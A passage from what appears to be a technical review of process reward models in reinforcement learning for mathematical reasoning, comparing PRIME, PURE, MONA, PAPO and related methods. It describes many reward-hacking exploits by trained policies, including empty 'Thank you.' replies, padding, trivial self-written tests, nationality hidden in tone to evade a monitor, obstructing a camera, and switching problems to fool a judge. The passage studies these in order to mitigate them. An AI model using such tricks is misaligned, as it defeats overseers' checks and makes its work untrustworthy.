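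An answer reward doesn't guarantee stability either. Jiaxuan Gao and colleagues used one in October 2024, and their policy still collapsed when they added raw scores from a frozen PRM.

AgentPRM comes closest to separating the two ways labels can help. Its policy never trains directly on task success, so the labels affect it only through the PRM. Success still rose over three rounds, which suggests that an updated PRM can provide the necessary information by itself. However, the procedure keeps whichever policy does best on validation tasks, which would hide a late decline.

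Choudhury's second method, InversePRM, needs no success labels. It trains the PRM to distinguish an expert's actions from those of the current and earlier policies. Starting from the same 64.9%, the policy reached 82.8% after one round and 86.6% after two, close to the expert's 91.0%. So a PRM can stay useful without success labels, but the 10,000 expert demonstrations also provided reliable information about what success looks like. None of these experiments shows that training the PRM on the policy's new solutions is enough when the labels are unreliable.

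The labels also determine which kinds of hacking an update can correct. Suppose the policy finds a phrase that the PRM overrates. If the phrase tends to lead to wrong answers, the next batch will contain many wrong solutions with high scores, and training the PRM on them will lower those scores. If the answers stay right, the solutions will still be labeled as good at every update. Updating on final answers can therefore protect accuracy while leaving flawed or padded reasoning in place.

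### What updating costs

Cui and colleagues' measurements largely resolve DeepSeek's objection about computation, at least for this kind of PRM. A training step took 680 seconds with PRIME and 531 seconds with RLOO on the answer reward alone, an increase of 28%, though they report it as 24%. Updating the PRM took 151 seconds, which accounts for the difference. PRIME needed 40% as many steps to reach the same training reward, so it got there in about half the time.

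PRIME adds proportionally less time for models that write long solutions, because writing takes up more of each training step. With a 1.5B model distilled from R1, the extra time fell to about 18%. Labelling one long R1 solution by sampling completions would take roughly 6 million tokens, by the earlier estimate, while PRIME only has to process the solution's own 8,800 or so tokens a few times.

A direct comparison of PRIME with VinePPO, a sampling method, supports the same conclusion. VinePPO estimates the value of each step by having the policy finish the solution several times. On a 1.1B model, 96 training steps of VinePPO took 13.9 hours and reached 18.4% accuracy on MATH problems, while PRIME took 1.2 hours and reached 18.8%.

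DeepSeek's other complaint, that retraining complicates the pipeline, is still partly valid. Shiping Gao and colleagues' failed updates show that a developer has to monitor the PRM's accuracy and balance its labels, and Cui and colleagues tested no model larger than 32B. The benefit is also less certain than the overhead. A developer could use the extra 28% for more training with the answer reward alone, and on the two Llama models that reward beat PRIME even without the extra training.

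## April 2025: judging a solution by its worst step

PRIME updates the PRM but still adds up its scores. PURE, another method from early 2025, leaves the PRM frozen and replaces the sum. *Stop Summation*, the paper on PURE, names summing as the main cause of PRM hacking. It appeared in April 2025 and later at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

Researchers who use a PRM to choose among finished solutions often rate each solution by its lowest step score, because one wrong step can invalidate the rest. When they train a policy on the same PRM, they usually add the scores up, so a solution can make up for a bad step by including more good ones. PURE removes this mismatch by using the lowest score in training too. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores, but in an earlier write-up of PURE, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) explain that a product wouldn't suit their PRM because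 the PRM gives wrong steps negative scores, and two of those would multiply to a positive number. The product also shrinks toward zero in long solutions.

### The sum and the minimum on one solution

Let $r_t$ be the process score of step $t$ in a solution with $n$ steps, and let $w$ be the worst step. PURE credits step $t$ with

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

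The table applies this to an invented solution whose third step is wrong.

| Step | Process score | Return under the sum | Return under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.5 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 3 (wrong) | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

Under the sum, step 1 has a return of 1.5 even though the solution contains a mistake. Two filler steps that score 0.9 each would raise this to 3.3. Under the minimum, step 1 gets −0.6 with or without the filler. An extra step can lower the minimum but can't raise it, so padding no longer increases the return.

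The minimum penalizes the two good opening steps for the third. An answer reward penalizes them just as heavily, since a wrong answer counts against every step. Unlike an answer reward, the minimum doesn't penalize the fourth step, which comes too late to affect the result.

In practice, PURE approximates the minimum by rescaling the scores:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

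The fraction is a softmax weight, which is larger for lower scores. The existing training code then adds up the rescaled scores. The temperature $T$ controls how closely the total follows the minimum. At PURE's setting of 0.1, the wrong step in the example has 99.995% of the weight, and the total is −0.6. At a temperature of 1, that step has 54% of the weight, and the total is −0.03. Two filler steps would then raise the total to 0.15, so padding would again be rewarded. The gain from padding is limited because a weighted average can't exceed the highest single score.

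*Stop Summation* reports average accuracy of 45.6% at a temperature of 0.1 and 42.8% at both 0.01 and 1. The paper describes all three runs as using some answer rewards, but on every benchmark the results at 0.1 match its main results for process scores alone, so two runs may have been mixed up.

The paper also shows how summing can encourage the policy to plan and discourage it from attempting the calculation. One solution from training had three planning steps followed by six solution steps, several of them wrong. Summing gave the first planning step a return of 2.54 and the first wrong step −1.07. With rescaled scores (at a temperature of 1), every return was negative, and the lowest, −0.32, fell on the first wrong step.

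### What happened in training

The PURE researchers built their PRM from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the human labels in PRM800K. It was good by the standards of early 2025, with an F1 score of 57.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for the human-labelled PRM in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. They trained three Qwen2.5 policies on about 8,000 MATH problems, using RLOO and a KL coefficient of 0.001, as weak as the one DeepSeek used for its 32B version of R1-Zero.

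Each policy was trained in three separate runs: with answer rewards alone, with process scores alone, and with process scores plus answer rewards on a tenth of the problems. A correct answer earned a reward of 1. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. The figures in brackets exclude AMC23, a set of competition problems.

| Policy | Start | Answer rewards | Process scores | Process scores, a tenth of answer keys |
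|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% (37.5%) | 48.3% (45.3%) | 49.3% (45.4%) | 53.3% (46.0%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% (35.2%) | 43.8% (41.0%) | 45.6% (42.0%) | 47.6% (44.5%) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% (31.9%) | 40.6% (37.0%) | 40.3% (37.9%) | 43.3% (40.4%) |

The paper's headline result of 53.3% depends heavily on AMC23, where the policy trained on the mixed rewards scored 82.5%, compared with 60.0% for answer rewards alone. AMC23 scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which implies 40 problems, so the gap is nine problems. On the other four benchmarks the lead is only 0.6 points. The other two policies kept a lead of more than 3 points without AMC23, so the mixture probably helps, though by less than in the headline result.

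Process scores alone did about as well as answer rewards. Both kinds of run that used process scores reached a given accuracy on MATH problems in about 30% of the steps that the answer-reward run needed. That is a strong result for a frozen PRM, but the PRM had probably been trained on labelled solutions to many of the same problems as the policies, because PRM800K also draws on MATH.

The table also omits what happened later in training, because every figure comes from the best checkpoint (a version of the policy, saved every 50 steps). With Qwen2.5-Math-7B and process scores alone, training accuracy fell sharply at about step 270 while the process reward rose. This is clear hacking by the two-curve test, and it happened in every run that used process scores alone. Cheng and colleagues took their process-only model from before the drop in accuracy. A developer doing the same would need some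 answer keys to know when to stop.

The answer-reward run kept improving on its training problems through all 500 steps. The process-only run, even with half the learning rate, therefore broke down while the answer reward was still helping. That is within the budget suggested earlier for testing whether ordinary training finds a flaw. This supports that reading of "inevitable" better than anything in DeepSeek's report, because PURE published its curves.

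### Is summing the cause?

The runs that summed the scores failed much sooner, collapsing at about step 25 both with process scores alone and with answer rewards added on a tenth of the problems. By step 80, average accuracy had fallen to about 30%, below the starting model's 39.5%. *Logs of PURE* (2025), the researchers' published training records, shows that by step 300 the process reward had risen while training accuracy had dropped to zero.

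This is good evidence that the minimum is safer when answer rewards are scarce. But another result in the same records weakens the claim in the paper's title. When the researchers supplied answer keys for all 8,000 problems, summing was stable too, and the two rules reached nearly the same accuracy (51.2% for summing and 50.9% for the minimum). Summing therefore can't be the whole explanation for the collapse.

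Summing isn't always safe with a full set of answer keys, as the collapse in Jiaxuan Gao and colleagues' experiments showed. Their PRM gave only positive scores, whereas PURE's could subtract reward for a wrong step, which may explain the difference. (Their repairs, Clip and Delta, prevented the collapse without using the minimum.)

The records also show that more answer keys didn't reliably improve results. With the minimum, average accuracy was 48.3% with 80 keys, 53.3% with 800 and 50.9% with 8,000. Most of this variation again comes from AMC23. Without it, the averages are 44.1%, 46.0% and 45.6%, so there is little reason to think 800 keys are better than 8,000. But 800 may be enough, which matters for subjects where checked answers are expensive.

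### Repetition that passes the answer check

Answer rewards didn't prevent every collapse. In another run, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with the minimum and answer rewards on a tenth of the problems, but doubled the weight of the process scores. Training collapsed at step 365.

For most of the run, wrong solutions were longer and more repetitive than right ones, without visible harm. At step 361, the first long, highly repetitive solutions with correct final answers appeared. They earned the full answer reward, and the PRM didn't penalize the repetition, because its training data contained no such text. Five updates later, accuracy had collapsed, and repetition kept spreading among both right and wrong solutions until about step 380.

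The researchers tried to fix this by giving no answer reward to repetitive solutions. Their detector measured how much of a solution's text recurred word for word. The policy learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms, which the detector missed, and training still collapsed.

This probably wasn't hacking by the two-curve test, because the rewards fell along with accuracy. It's closer to a failure of the answer reward, which the PRM made worse by missing a problem it could have caught. The doubled weight may have contributed, but a single run can't establish that.

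*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a study of AI agents that edit video, gives clearer evidence that the weight on process scores matters. With a fixed weight, process reward kept rising after update 30 while outcome reward fell. The agent kept gathering evidence with its tools and often stopped before producing a final result. The researchers then reduced the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30, which mitigated the hacking. With this change, the agent averaged 0.568 across three types of task, only slightly above the 0.559 from training on outcomes alone.

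### Three exploits and their causes

*Stop Summation* sorts the hacking its researchers observed into three types, with a different cause for each.

**Thinking without solving.** One policy, asked to compute a sum of three trigonometric terms, wrote seven steps with headings such as "Combine Results to Compute the Final Value". It described which identities to use but never substituted a number or gave an answer. Such planning steps are rarely wrong, so the PRM scores them highly, while real calculations risk a negative score. Summing the step scores therefore gives planning a large advantage. Using the lowest step score instead removes most of that advantage because extra planning steps can't raise it.

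The researchers used blank lines to divide solutions into steps. In some runs, the policy stopped writing blank lines, so the PRM scored the whole solution as a single step. One such solution places the vertices of an isosceles triangle in the wrong positions and finds a median of √545, but the correct length is 30. With only one score for the whole solution, the PRM cannot single out the mistake.

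The baseline caused this exploit. In these runs, the researchers took the average score per step in the other attempts and subtracted it from the score of each step in a solution. If that average is 0.1 and two solutions each have a total process reward of 0.5, the advantage at the start is 0.4 for a solution with one step and −0.1 for a solution with six. *Logs of PURE* shows the policy drifting toward one step per solution. The researchers replaced this baseline with one calculated per token, using the maximum length instead of each solution's actual length, so the number of steps no longer affected the comparison.

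When the researchers used process scores alone, the most common exploit was an empty reply. The policy wrote only "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. This exploit ended those runs, and other groups have since seen it too. The PRM scores each step using only the question and the steps so far, so its score for "Thank you." can't account for the fact that nothing follows. The phrase contains no mathematical error, so it can get a high score.

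### Why the minimum can't stop an empty reply

Adding a step can never raise the minimum, which protects it against padding but makes this last exploit worse. Removing a step can never lower the minimum if the other scores stay the same, so a policy can protect its reward by writing less. Suppose each step of an honest solution has a 5% chance of getting a low score. A ten-step solution would avoid low scores about 60% of the time, and a one-step reply 95% of the time. If "Thank you." reliably scores 0.9, it beats every honest solution with a step below 0.9.

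Summing would at least reward a long, sound solution more than a short, polite one. Ten steps at 0.8 have a sum of 8 but a minimum of 0.8. Choosing between the two rules therefore partly means choosing which exploit to encourage, too much text with summing or too little with the minimum.

*Stop Summation* calls hacking inevitable when training relies solely on a PRM, and blames the left-to-right design of current discriminative PRMs. By May 2026, *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* was describing this as the general view. *Stop Summation*'s claim is narrower than DeepSeek's because it doesn't cover training that also uses some answer rewards. *Stop Summation* also proposes remedies, including generative PRMs and retraining the PRM as the policy changes.

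Even the narrower claim goes further than the experiments, which show only that one frozen PRM, trained on one dataset, failed repeatedly in one training setup. A PRM that reads from left to right could still notice that a solution is incomplete. A developer could add a marker at the end and train the PRM to give a low score when the marker comes too early. A simpler defence would be to reject any reply without a final answer, which doesn't require knowing the correct answer. PURE used no reward for format, so its results don't rule out this defence. The policy might respond with a bare guess, but the PRM would then have a mathematical claim to judge.

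Answer keys for a tenth of the problems prevented the exploit for 500 steps, but a rough calculation suggests that they didn't remove the incentive. Right answers were rewarded on only a tenth of the problems, so that reward added at most 0.1 per attempt on average. If honest solutions are right 70% of the time, with a lowest score of 0.8 when they are right and −0.6 when they are wrong, their average reward is 0.7 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.45. A "Thank you." that scores 0.9 would receive twice as much.

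If the real scores were similar to these, the answer rewards must have worked by keeping the policy away from empty replies early on, before it had written enough of them to learn to exploit them. A policy that has found a good way to solve problems may rarely write an empty reply, so training has little chance to reinforce one. This protection would still be useful, but it might not last through several thousand training steps.

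### Weighting every step

In *Step-GRPO*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) object to using the minimum step score because one harmless detour can determine the score of a whole solution. The same problem arises when scoring models like R1.

Li and colleagues combine all the step scores into one reward for the solution. They call their rule "step-attention", after the mechanism that language models use to relate one word to another. The name suggests a learned weighting, but a fixed formula sets the weights. Let $p_i$ be the score of step $i$, limited to between 0 and 1. The reward for a solution with $n$ steps is

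$$R = \frac{1}{n \ln(n+e)} \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_{ij}\,p_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{Q_iQ_j/T}}{\sum_{k} e^{Q_iQ_k/T}}, \qquad Q_i = p_i + \frac{1}{\sqrt{i}}$$

A step's weight rises with $Q$, which is larger for steps that come early and for steps that already score well. This is nearly the opposite of PURE's weighting. In the four-step example, the wrong step's score becomes 0, and the weighted average at their temperature of 0.3 is about 0.85, compared with 0.53 for a plain average. The formula is intended to emphasize critical steps, but here it gives almost no weight to the step that makes the solution wrong.

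The formula discourages padding by dividing the reward by $\ln(n+e)$, where $n$ is the number of steps. This lowers the example's reward from 0.85 to 0.45. Adding two more steps that score 0.9 would lower it further, to at most 0.42. But a one-step reply that scores 0.9 would earn 0.69, so the formula favours short replies even more than the minimum does.

Li and colleagues avoid that problem with their other rewards. They weight format, correct answers and process scores in the ratio 1:4:3. After weighting, a single perfect step would earn about 2.3 in process reward, while a correct answer would earn 4. The frozen PRM's reward therefore can't outweigh the reward for a correct answer on problems that the policy can solve.

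Their results are good for the cost. They trained a 1.5B model distilled from R1 for about $38. On AIME 2024, its accuracy rose from 28.7% to 36.7%, or by two or three problems out of 30, and its average solution shrank from 11,815 tokens to 2,779. In a comparison on a different 1.5B model, step-attention also beat using the minimum, average or maximum of the step scores, of which the maximum helped least.

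This is weak evidence about hacking, though. Accuracy rose under all five rules that Li and colleagues compared, including the minimum, so none of the runs shows process scores rising while accuracy falls. Solutions grew longer under the three simpler rules and shorter under step-attention. The length factor alone, without the weights, could explain the difference in length.

### Crediting each step only for itself

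A more drastic option is to stop later rewards from affecting earlier steps at all. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind study from January 2025, propose this for future AI systems whose plans people can't reliably evaluate. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action for its own reward plus all the reward that follows. MONA trains the policy to choose

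$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \left[\, r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \,\right]$$

where $s$ is the current situation, $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action $a$ will be later. The overseer must make this judgement without seeing what the action leads to. If the process scores in the four-step example served as approval, the returns would simply be 0.9, 0.8, −0.6 and 0.4.

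MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which two or more steps together produce an undeserved reward that none of them could produce alone. An early step might set up a trick that a later step exploits. MONA gives the early step no credit for the later reward, so training doesn't reinforce the setup.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A fixed language model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the policy learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same expected output, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned high reward but did poorly on separate,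 high-quality tests. The MONA policy earned less reward but wrote better code. The pattern held across ten runs of each method.

The second setting was a simulated loan review. The policy first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality and then decided whether to approve the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinary policy learned to hide nationality in its tone. It described the same income and expenses as a "very low debt-to-income ratio" for a Welsh applicant and as leaving "very little disposable income" for an English one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its performance dropped sharply. The swap didn't affect the MONA policy, which performed about as well as possible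 without using nationality.

The third was a small grid world in which an agent earned a reward for pushing a block into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the task after the first block, but the agent could obstruct the camera's view and push in a second one. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, while the MONA agent pushed in one block as intended.

These experiments are direct evidence that scoring intermediate steps doesn't by itself prevent hacking, because both methods used step-level rewards and differed only in the credit assignment rule. But the experiments are small demonstrations. The two language-model settings had only two steps each, and the researchers designed all three settings to contain a multi-step exploit.

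MONA also restricts where process scores can come from. In another loan experiment, the researchers set the approval for a rewritten application by having a frozen copy of the policy finish the task and checking the result. The policy learned to steer the frozen copy with its tone, and hacking returned. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval shouldn't depend on outcomes, which rules out labels from sampled completions like those in *Math-Shepherd*. Human correctness labels like PRM800K's would satisfy this rule, but they don't measure how useful a step will be.

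MONA also wouldn't fix the exploit that ended PURE's process-only runs. "Thank you." is a single step with an undeserved score, so crediting each step only for itself would reinforce it. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't prevent single-step hacking. They argue that such hacks are often easier to detect, which is probably true of "Thank you." but less true of a subtle false step in a long proof.

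MONA could reduce performance substantially. In theory, it finds the best possible policy if the overseer's approval is perfect, and it does at least as well as an expert if the approval reflects how well that expert would do from each point. With less accurate approval, the agent in the grid world needed to look further ahead to complete its task, which brought back some of the risk of hacking. A policy trained with MONA will also tend to miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognize. The researchers give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a mistake. They don't recommend MONA for current systems.

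The drawback would be especially serious in mathematics. If MONA were applied to each step of a solution, the answer reward would train only the final step, and every earlier step would depend entirely on the overseer's approval. A developer with an answer key would lose most of the benefit of the most reliable signal available, to prevent a kind of hacking that didn't end PURE's runs.

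## From August 2025: letting process scores count only when the answer is right

Checking answers against a key gives the most reliable reward in this dispute, but policies can hack that reward too. A right answer earns the same reward whether or not the reasoning supports it, so a policy can increase its reward by remembering answers, guessing well or making errors that cancel out. This is the main reason to keep using process scores where an answer key exists. From August 2025, several groups tried to improve the reasoning without causing PRM hacking, mostly by counting process scores only for solutions with right answers.

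### Right answers from unsound reasoning

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 4B Qwen3 model by rewarding right answers, then had four annotators with advanced mathematical training read its solutions. Of 403 solutions with right answers, the annotators judged 152 (38%) unsound. Some tested a rule on a few cases and declared it proven. Others divided by a variable without checking that it wasn't zero. Still others contained a "miracle step", in which a failed derivation suddenly produces the right result. One solution set up a wrong equation, solved it to get x = −827, and gave the correct value, 73, in the next step.

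The share of right answers with unsound reasoning was much higher on harder problems. Across solutions from this policy and a second one described below, the annotators rejected 14% of those with right answers on MATH, 41% on AIME and 53% on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems. Larger models had the same problem in 2025. On 32 questions chosen because the small model's right answers all had unsound reasoning, GPT-5 reached the right answer 29 times, but its reasoning was unsound in four of those cases.

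*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar figure. Claude judged 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found flawed reasoning in 26% of those with right answers. In one training example, the task is to find the minimum number of weighings needed to identify a counterfeit among four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. The solution starts by weighing the two lightest against the two heaviest, which wouldn't balance even if every coin were genuine, but it still gives the correct answer of two.

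Flawed solutions alone don't show that training rewards the flaws. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that the policy reasons soundly and $\epsilon$ the chance that unsound reasoning happens to give the right answer. If sound reasoning always succeeds, the expected answer reward is

$$\alpha + \epsilon(1-\alpha) = (1-\epsilon)\,\alpha + \epsilon$$

Ye and colleagues use this formula to explain "outcome reward hacking", in which reward rises without better reasoning. Under the formula, this can happen only if the policy can raise $\epsilon$. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.6 and $\epsilon$ is 0.2, which gives an expected reward of 0.68. Reasoning soundly more often, so that $\alpha$ rises to 0.75, would raise the expected reward to 0.80. So would raising $\epsilon$ to 0.5, which means reaching the right answer in half of the attempts with unsound reasoning.

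A policy that remembers answers can be right more often without sound reasoning. Mang and colleagues made their policy answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the right one for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one only about 6% of the time. The policy's 64 answers included the right one for 83% of problems with miracle steps and 63% of problems with other kinds of unsound solution. This is consistent with the policy recalling answers it saw in pretraining, though Mang and colleagues call the link correlational. They also don't report how often right answers came from unsound solutions before training on answer rewards, which would be the most direct test of whether that training made the problem worse.

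### Replacing the answer reward with a marking scheme

Mang and colleagues then dropped the answer reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for each training problem, and a 4B model learned to score whole solutions against it. A new copy of the policy trained for 200 steps with these scores as its only reward.

The annotators judged 153 of this policy's 457 right-answer solutions unsound, or 33%. The policy improved by solving more problems properly, with sound solutions rising from 251 to 304. It did not give up bad shortcuts, since the number of unsound solutions barely changed.

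The paper's headline figures are much larger. Miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50, in a bigger sample sorted by type of error. But this count excludes solutions that received full marks from Gemini because, the paper argues, a rubric reward can't correct them. If the policy had learned to write unsound solutions that satisfy the rubric, the count would miss many of them.

The other main figure, the chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts at an AIME problem has both a right answer and reasoning that Gemini accepts, rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Gemini is a strict judge, and annotators in the human comparison accepted 93 of the 388 solutions it called unsound. It also wrongly accepted a few unsound solutions, and one such mistake in 1,024 attempts is enough for a problem to count as a success. Neither error favoured the rubric-trained policy, so the comparison is more trustworthy than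 the percentages.

We can't conclude much about stability from such a short run. PURE's process-only run lasted about 270 steps before it collapsed. Mang and colleagues also kept their scorer frozen, and they warn that a fixed scorer may become less suitable as the policy improves.

### Adding and gating

A more cautious approach is to keep the answer reward and add a process score to it. Let $c$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, let $p$ be the process score, and let $w$ be its weight:

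$$R = c + wp$$

A wrong solution gets a higher reward than a right one whenever its process score $p$ is higher by more than $1/w$. If $p$ is a sum over steps, a policy can exceed that margin by writing more steps, which is how the additive mix of October 2024 failed. If $p$ is an average between 0 and 1 and $w$ is below 1, a wrong solution can't get a higher reward than a right one.

That limit doesn't make adding process scores safe, because training compares attempts at the same problem with each other. Suppose all four attempts at a hard problem are wrong and have process scores of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. Under GRPO, the last attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58, the same as in a group with one right answer and three wrong ones. A difference of 0.1 in the process score therefore pushes the policy toward a wrong solution as strongly as a correct answer would push it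 toward a right one. Lowering $w$ doesn't help, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks in proportion to $w$.

Gating multiplies the process score by the answer reward:

$$R = c + c\,p$$

Every wrong solution now earns 0, however good its reasoning looks, so a group of only wrong solutions produces no update. Right solutions earn between 1 and 2, depending on their process scores. When every attempt is right, an answer reward alone produces no update, but the gated reward still gives more to the attempts with better process scores.

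### Code that passes its tests

*Posterior-GRPO* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to programming and adds a reward for correct format. A 7B reward model scores the reasoning as a whole, and that score counts only if the solution passes every test. To train the reward model, Fan and colleagues had a language model write a line of reasoning for each problem, then an improved version and a deliberately damaged one. The reward model learned to give the better of any two versions a higher score.

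Training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on test results raised its average accuracy on code benchmarks from 50.4% to 54.9%, and adding the gated score raised it to 57.4%. The method also worked in mathematics, where a different policy averaged 51.5% with the gated score and 48.0% without it. Two extra AIME problems out of 30 account for most of that difference.

These gains are surprising because the reward model did poorly on the closest available test. When choosing between sound reasoning behind correct code and flawed reasoning behind incorrect code, it got 58.3% of 187 pairs right, where guessing would get 50%. It did far better on an existing benchmark of code and mathematics solutions. The gate may make a weak reward model usable, because the model's mistakes can only change the order of solutions that already work.

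Fan and colleagues also tried a softer gate, which multiplied the reasoning score by the share of tests passed. It did worse throughout the first 500 steps on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems. The researchers attribute this to the policy exploiting unreliable scores on faulty code. That is plausible, but they don't show those scores rising as accuracy stalls, and the softer gate could also have done worse because it added noise.

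### Process scores that only choose the training examples

Ye and colleagues keep process scores out of the reward altogether. Their method, PROF, generates more solutions than it needs and uses a PRM to decide which ones to train on:

1. The policy writes several solutions to a problem, and a program checks the answers.
2. The PRM scores every step, and PROF averages the scores for each solution. It subtracts a penalty from solutions with only one step or with too many.
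3. PROF separates right solutions from wrong ones and decides how many of each to keep, as close to half and half as possible.
4. It keeps the right solutions with the highest averages. In one version it picks the wrong solutions at random, and in the other it keeps those with the weakest process scores.
5. The policy trains on the remaining solutions with the answer reward alone.

If PROF has five right and three wrong solutions and can keep four, it keeps the two right ones with the highest process scores and two of the wrong ones. Both right solutions then get the same advantage. A wrong solution with high process scores may go unpenalized, but it is never rewarded for those scores. The penalty in the second step also discourages the single-step solutions that PURE's policies learned to write.

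For a 1.5B policy, the two versions of PROF averaged 40.2% and 39.6% over five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.2% for GRPO with answer rewards alone. Adding the process scores to the reward instead lowered the average to 35.3%. This additive version weighted the average step score by 0.8, so by Ye and colleagues' description no wrong solution could earn more than a right one. Groups with no right answers may have caused the drop.

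The filter is fairly crude. When it dropped the lower-scoring half of the solutions with right answers, it removed 66% of those with flawed reasoning, compared with the 50% expected from dropping half at random. This would reduce the share of flawed solutions in that group from 26% to about 18%, and roughly two-thirds of the discarded solutions would be sound. These mistakes are tolerable because discarding a solution wastes only the compute used to generate it. Ye and colleagues report that PROF kept a lead of almost 2% over the baseline when both used the same amount of compute.

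### Two advantages on separate scales

The most detailed test of gating is *PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, March 2026), which trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 mathematics problems with several different rewards. The paper calls its scorer a PRM, but it grades the whole solution against a rubric rather than scoring individual steps. The scorer is GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, which reads each solution alongside a reference solution and gives 0 for a fatal flaw, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, and 1 for fully correct reasoning.

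With this score as the only reward, accuracy on OlympiadBench reached 44.0% by step 300, close to the peak of 46.3% that training on the answer reward reached around step 750. Then the solutions grew much longer and accuracy slipped. After step 600 it fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the average score rose to the maximum of 1.0. The policy was clearly hacking the score by then, while the policy trained on the answer reward was still improving.

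Tan and colleagues asked the collapsed policy to find every positive integer n for which n² + 1 divides n! + 1. In all three attempts, it worked on the question for 1,500 to 2,000 tokens and then switched to the same unrelated exercise about perpendicular vectors, which it solved neatly. The policy had learned to get this kind of trick past the judge, even though the judge had a reference solution for every training problem.

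Multiplying the score by the answer reward ($R = c\,p$) prevented the collapse but hardly helped otherwise, with a peak of 46.7%. PAPO keeps the two signals apart until after GRPO's rescaling. For a right answer, the advantage is

$$A = \frac{c - \bar{c}}{\sigma_c} + \frac{p - \bar{p}_{\text{right}}}{\sigma_{p,\text{right}}}$$

where the first average and standard deviation cover all attempts at the problem and the second pair covers only the right ones. A wrong answer gets the first term alone. The next table works through an invented group of four attempts.

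| Attempt | Rubric score | Advantage, answer reward alone | Advantage, multiplied reward | Advantage, PAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, fully sound | 1 | 1.00 | 1.51 | 2.00 |
| Right, with a gap | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Wrong | not used | −1.00 | −0.90 | −1.00 |
| Wrong | not used | −1.00 | −0.90 | −1.00 |

PAPO reached 51.3% on OlympiadBench and was still ahead at step 1,090, when the answer-reward run had fallen to 43.0%. It beat the answer reward in 28 of 30 comparisons across five models and six benchmarks, including a 5.5-point gain on OlympiadBench for a 14B policy. These comparisons are by training step, so they don't account for the computation used by PAPO's judge, which writes an analysis of every right answer.

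Tan and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to groups in which every attempt is right. Under the answer reward, the share of samples with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% as the policy improved, while under PAPO it was about 44%. This explains why PAPO beat the answer reward, but not why it beat multiplication. When every answer is right, multiplying by 1 leaves the rubric scores unchanged, so PAPO and multiplication give identical advantages. PAPO's gain over multiplication must therefore come from mixed groups, where it separates right answers with sound reasoning from those with flawed reasoning more sharply.

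That sharper separation has a drawback that Tan and colleagues don't discuss. Suppose eight of 16 attempts are right, and seven of those score 1 for their reasoning while the eighth scores 0.5 because of a minor omission. The eighth gets 1.00 for its answer and −2.65 for its reasoning, a total of −1.65. Each wrong attempt gets −1.00, so training would discourage a nearly perfect solution more than a wrong one. This can't happen in groups of eight, the size used in the main runs, but a developer who used larger groups would need to limit the reasoning term.

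PAPO is good evidence against the claim that hacking is inevitable however process scores are used, at least for problems with an answer key. The judge's scores ruined the policy when used alone. But scores from the same judge improved it well past the point where the answer reward had stopped helping, once they were scaled separately and counted only when the answer was right.

### A guarantee from reward shaping

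In *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026) look for a mathematical guarantee instead. They build on potential-based shaping, the method from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) that underlies progress rewards.

Let $s_0$ be the problem, $s_t$ the text after step $t$, and $s_n$ the finished solution. A potential $\Phi$ assigns a number to each of these, for instance a PRM's estimate of the chance of success. Ng, Harada and Russell's condition is that the extra reward for step $t$ must have the form

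$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1})$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. In a task that ends, every finished solution must also have the same potential, usually set to zero. Adding up the discounted rewards gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\gamma^{t-1}F_t = \big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots + \big[\gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \gamma^{n-1}\Phi(s_{n-1})\big]$$

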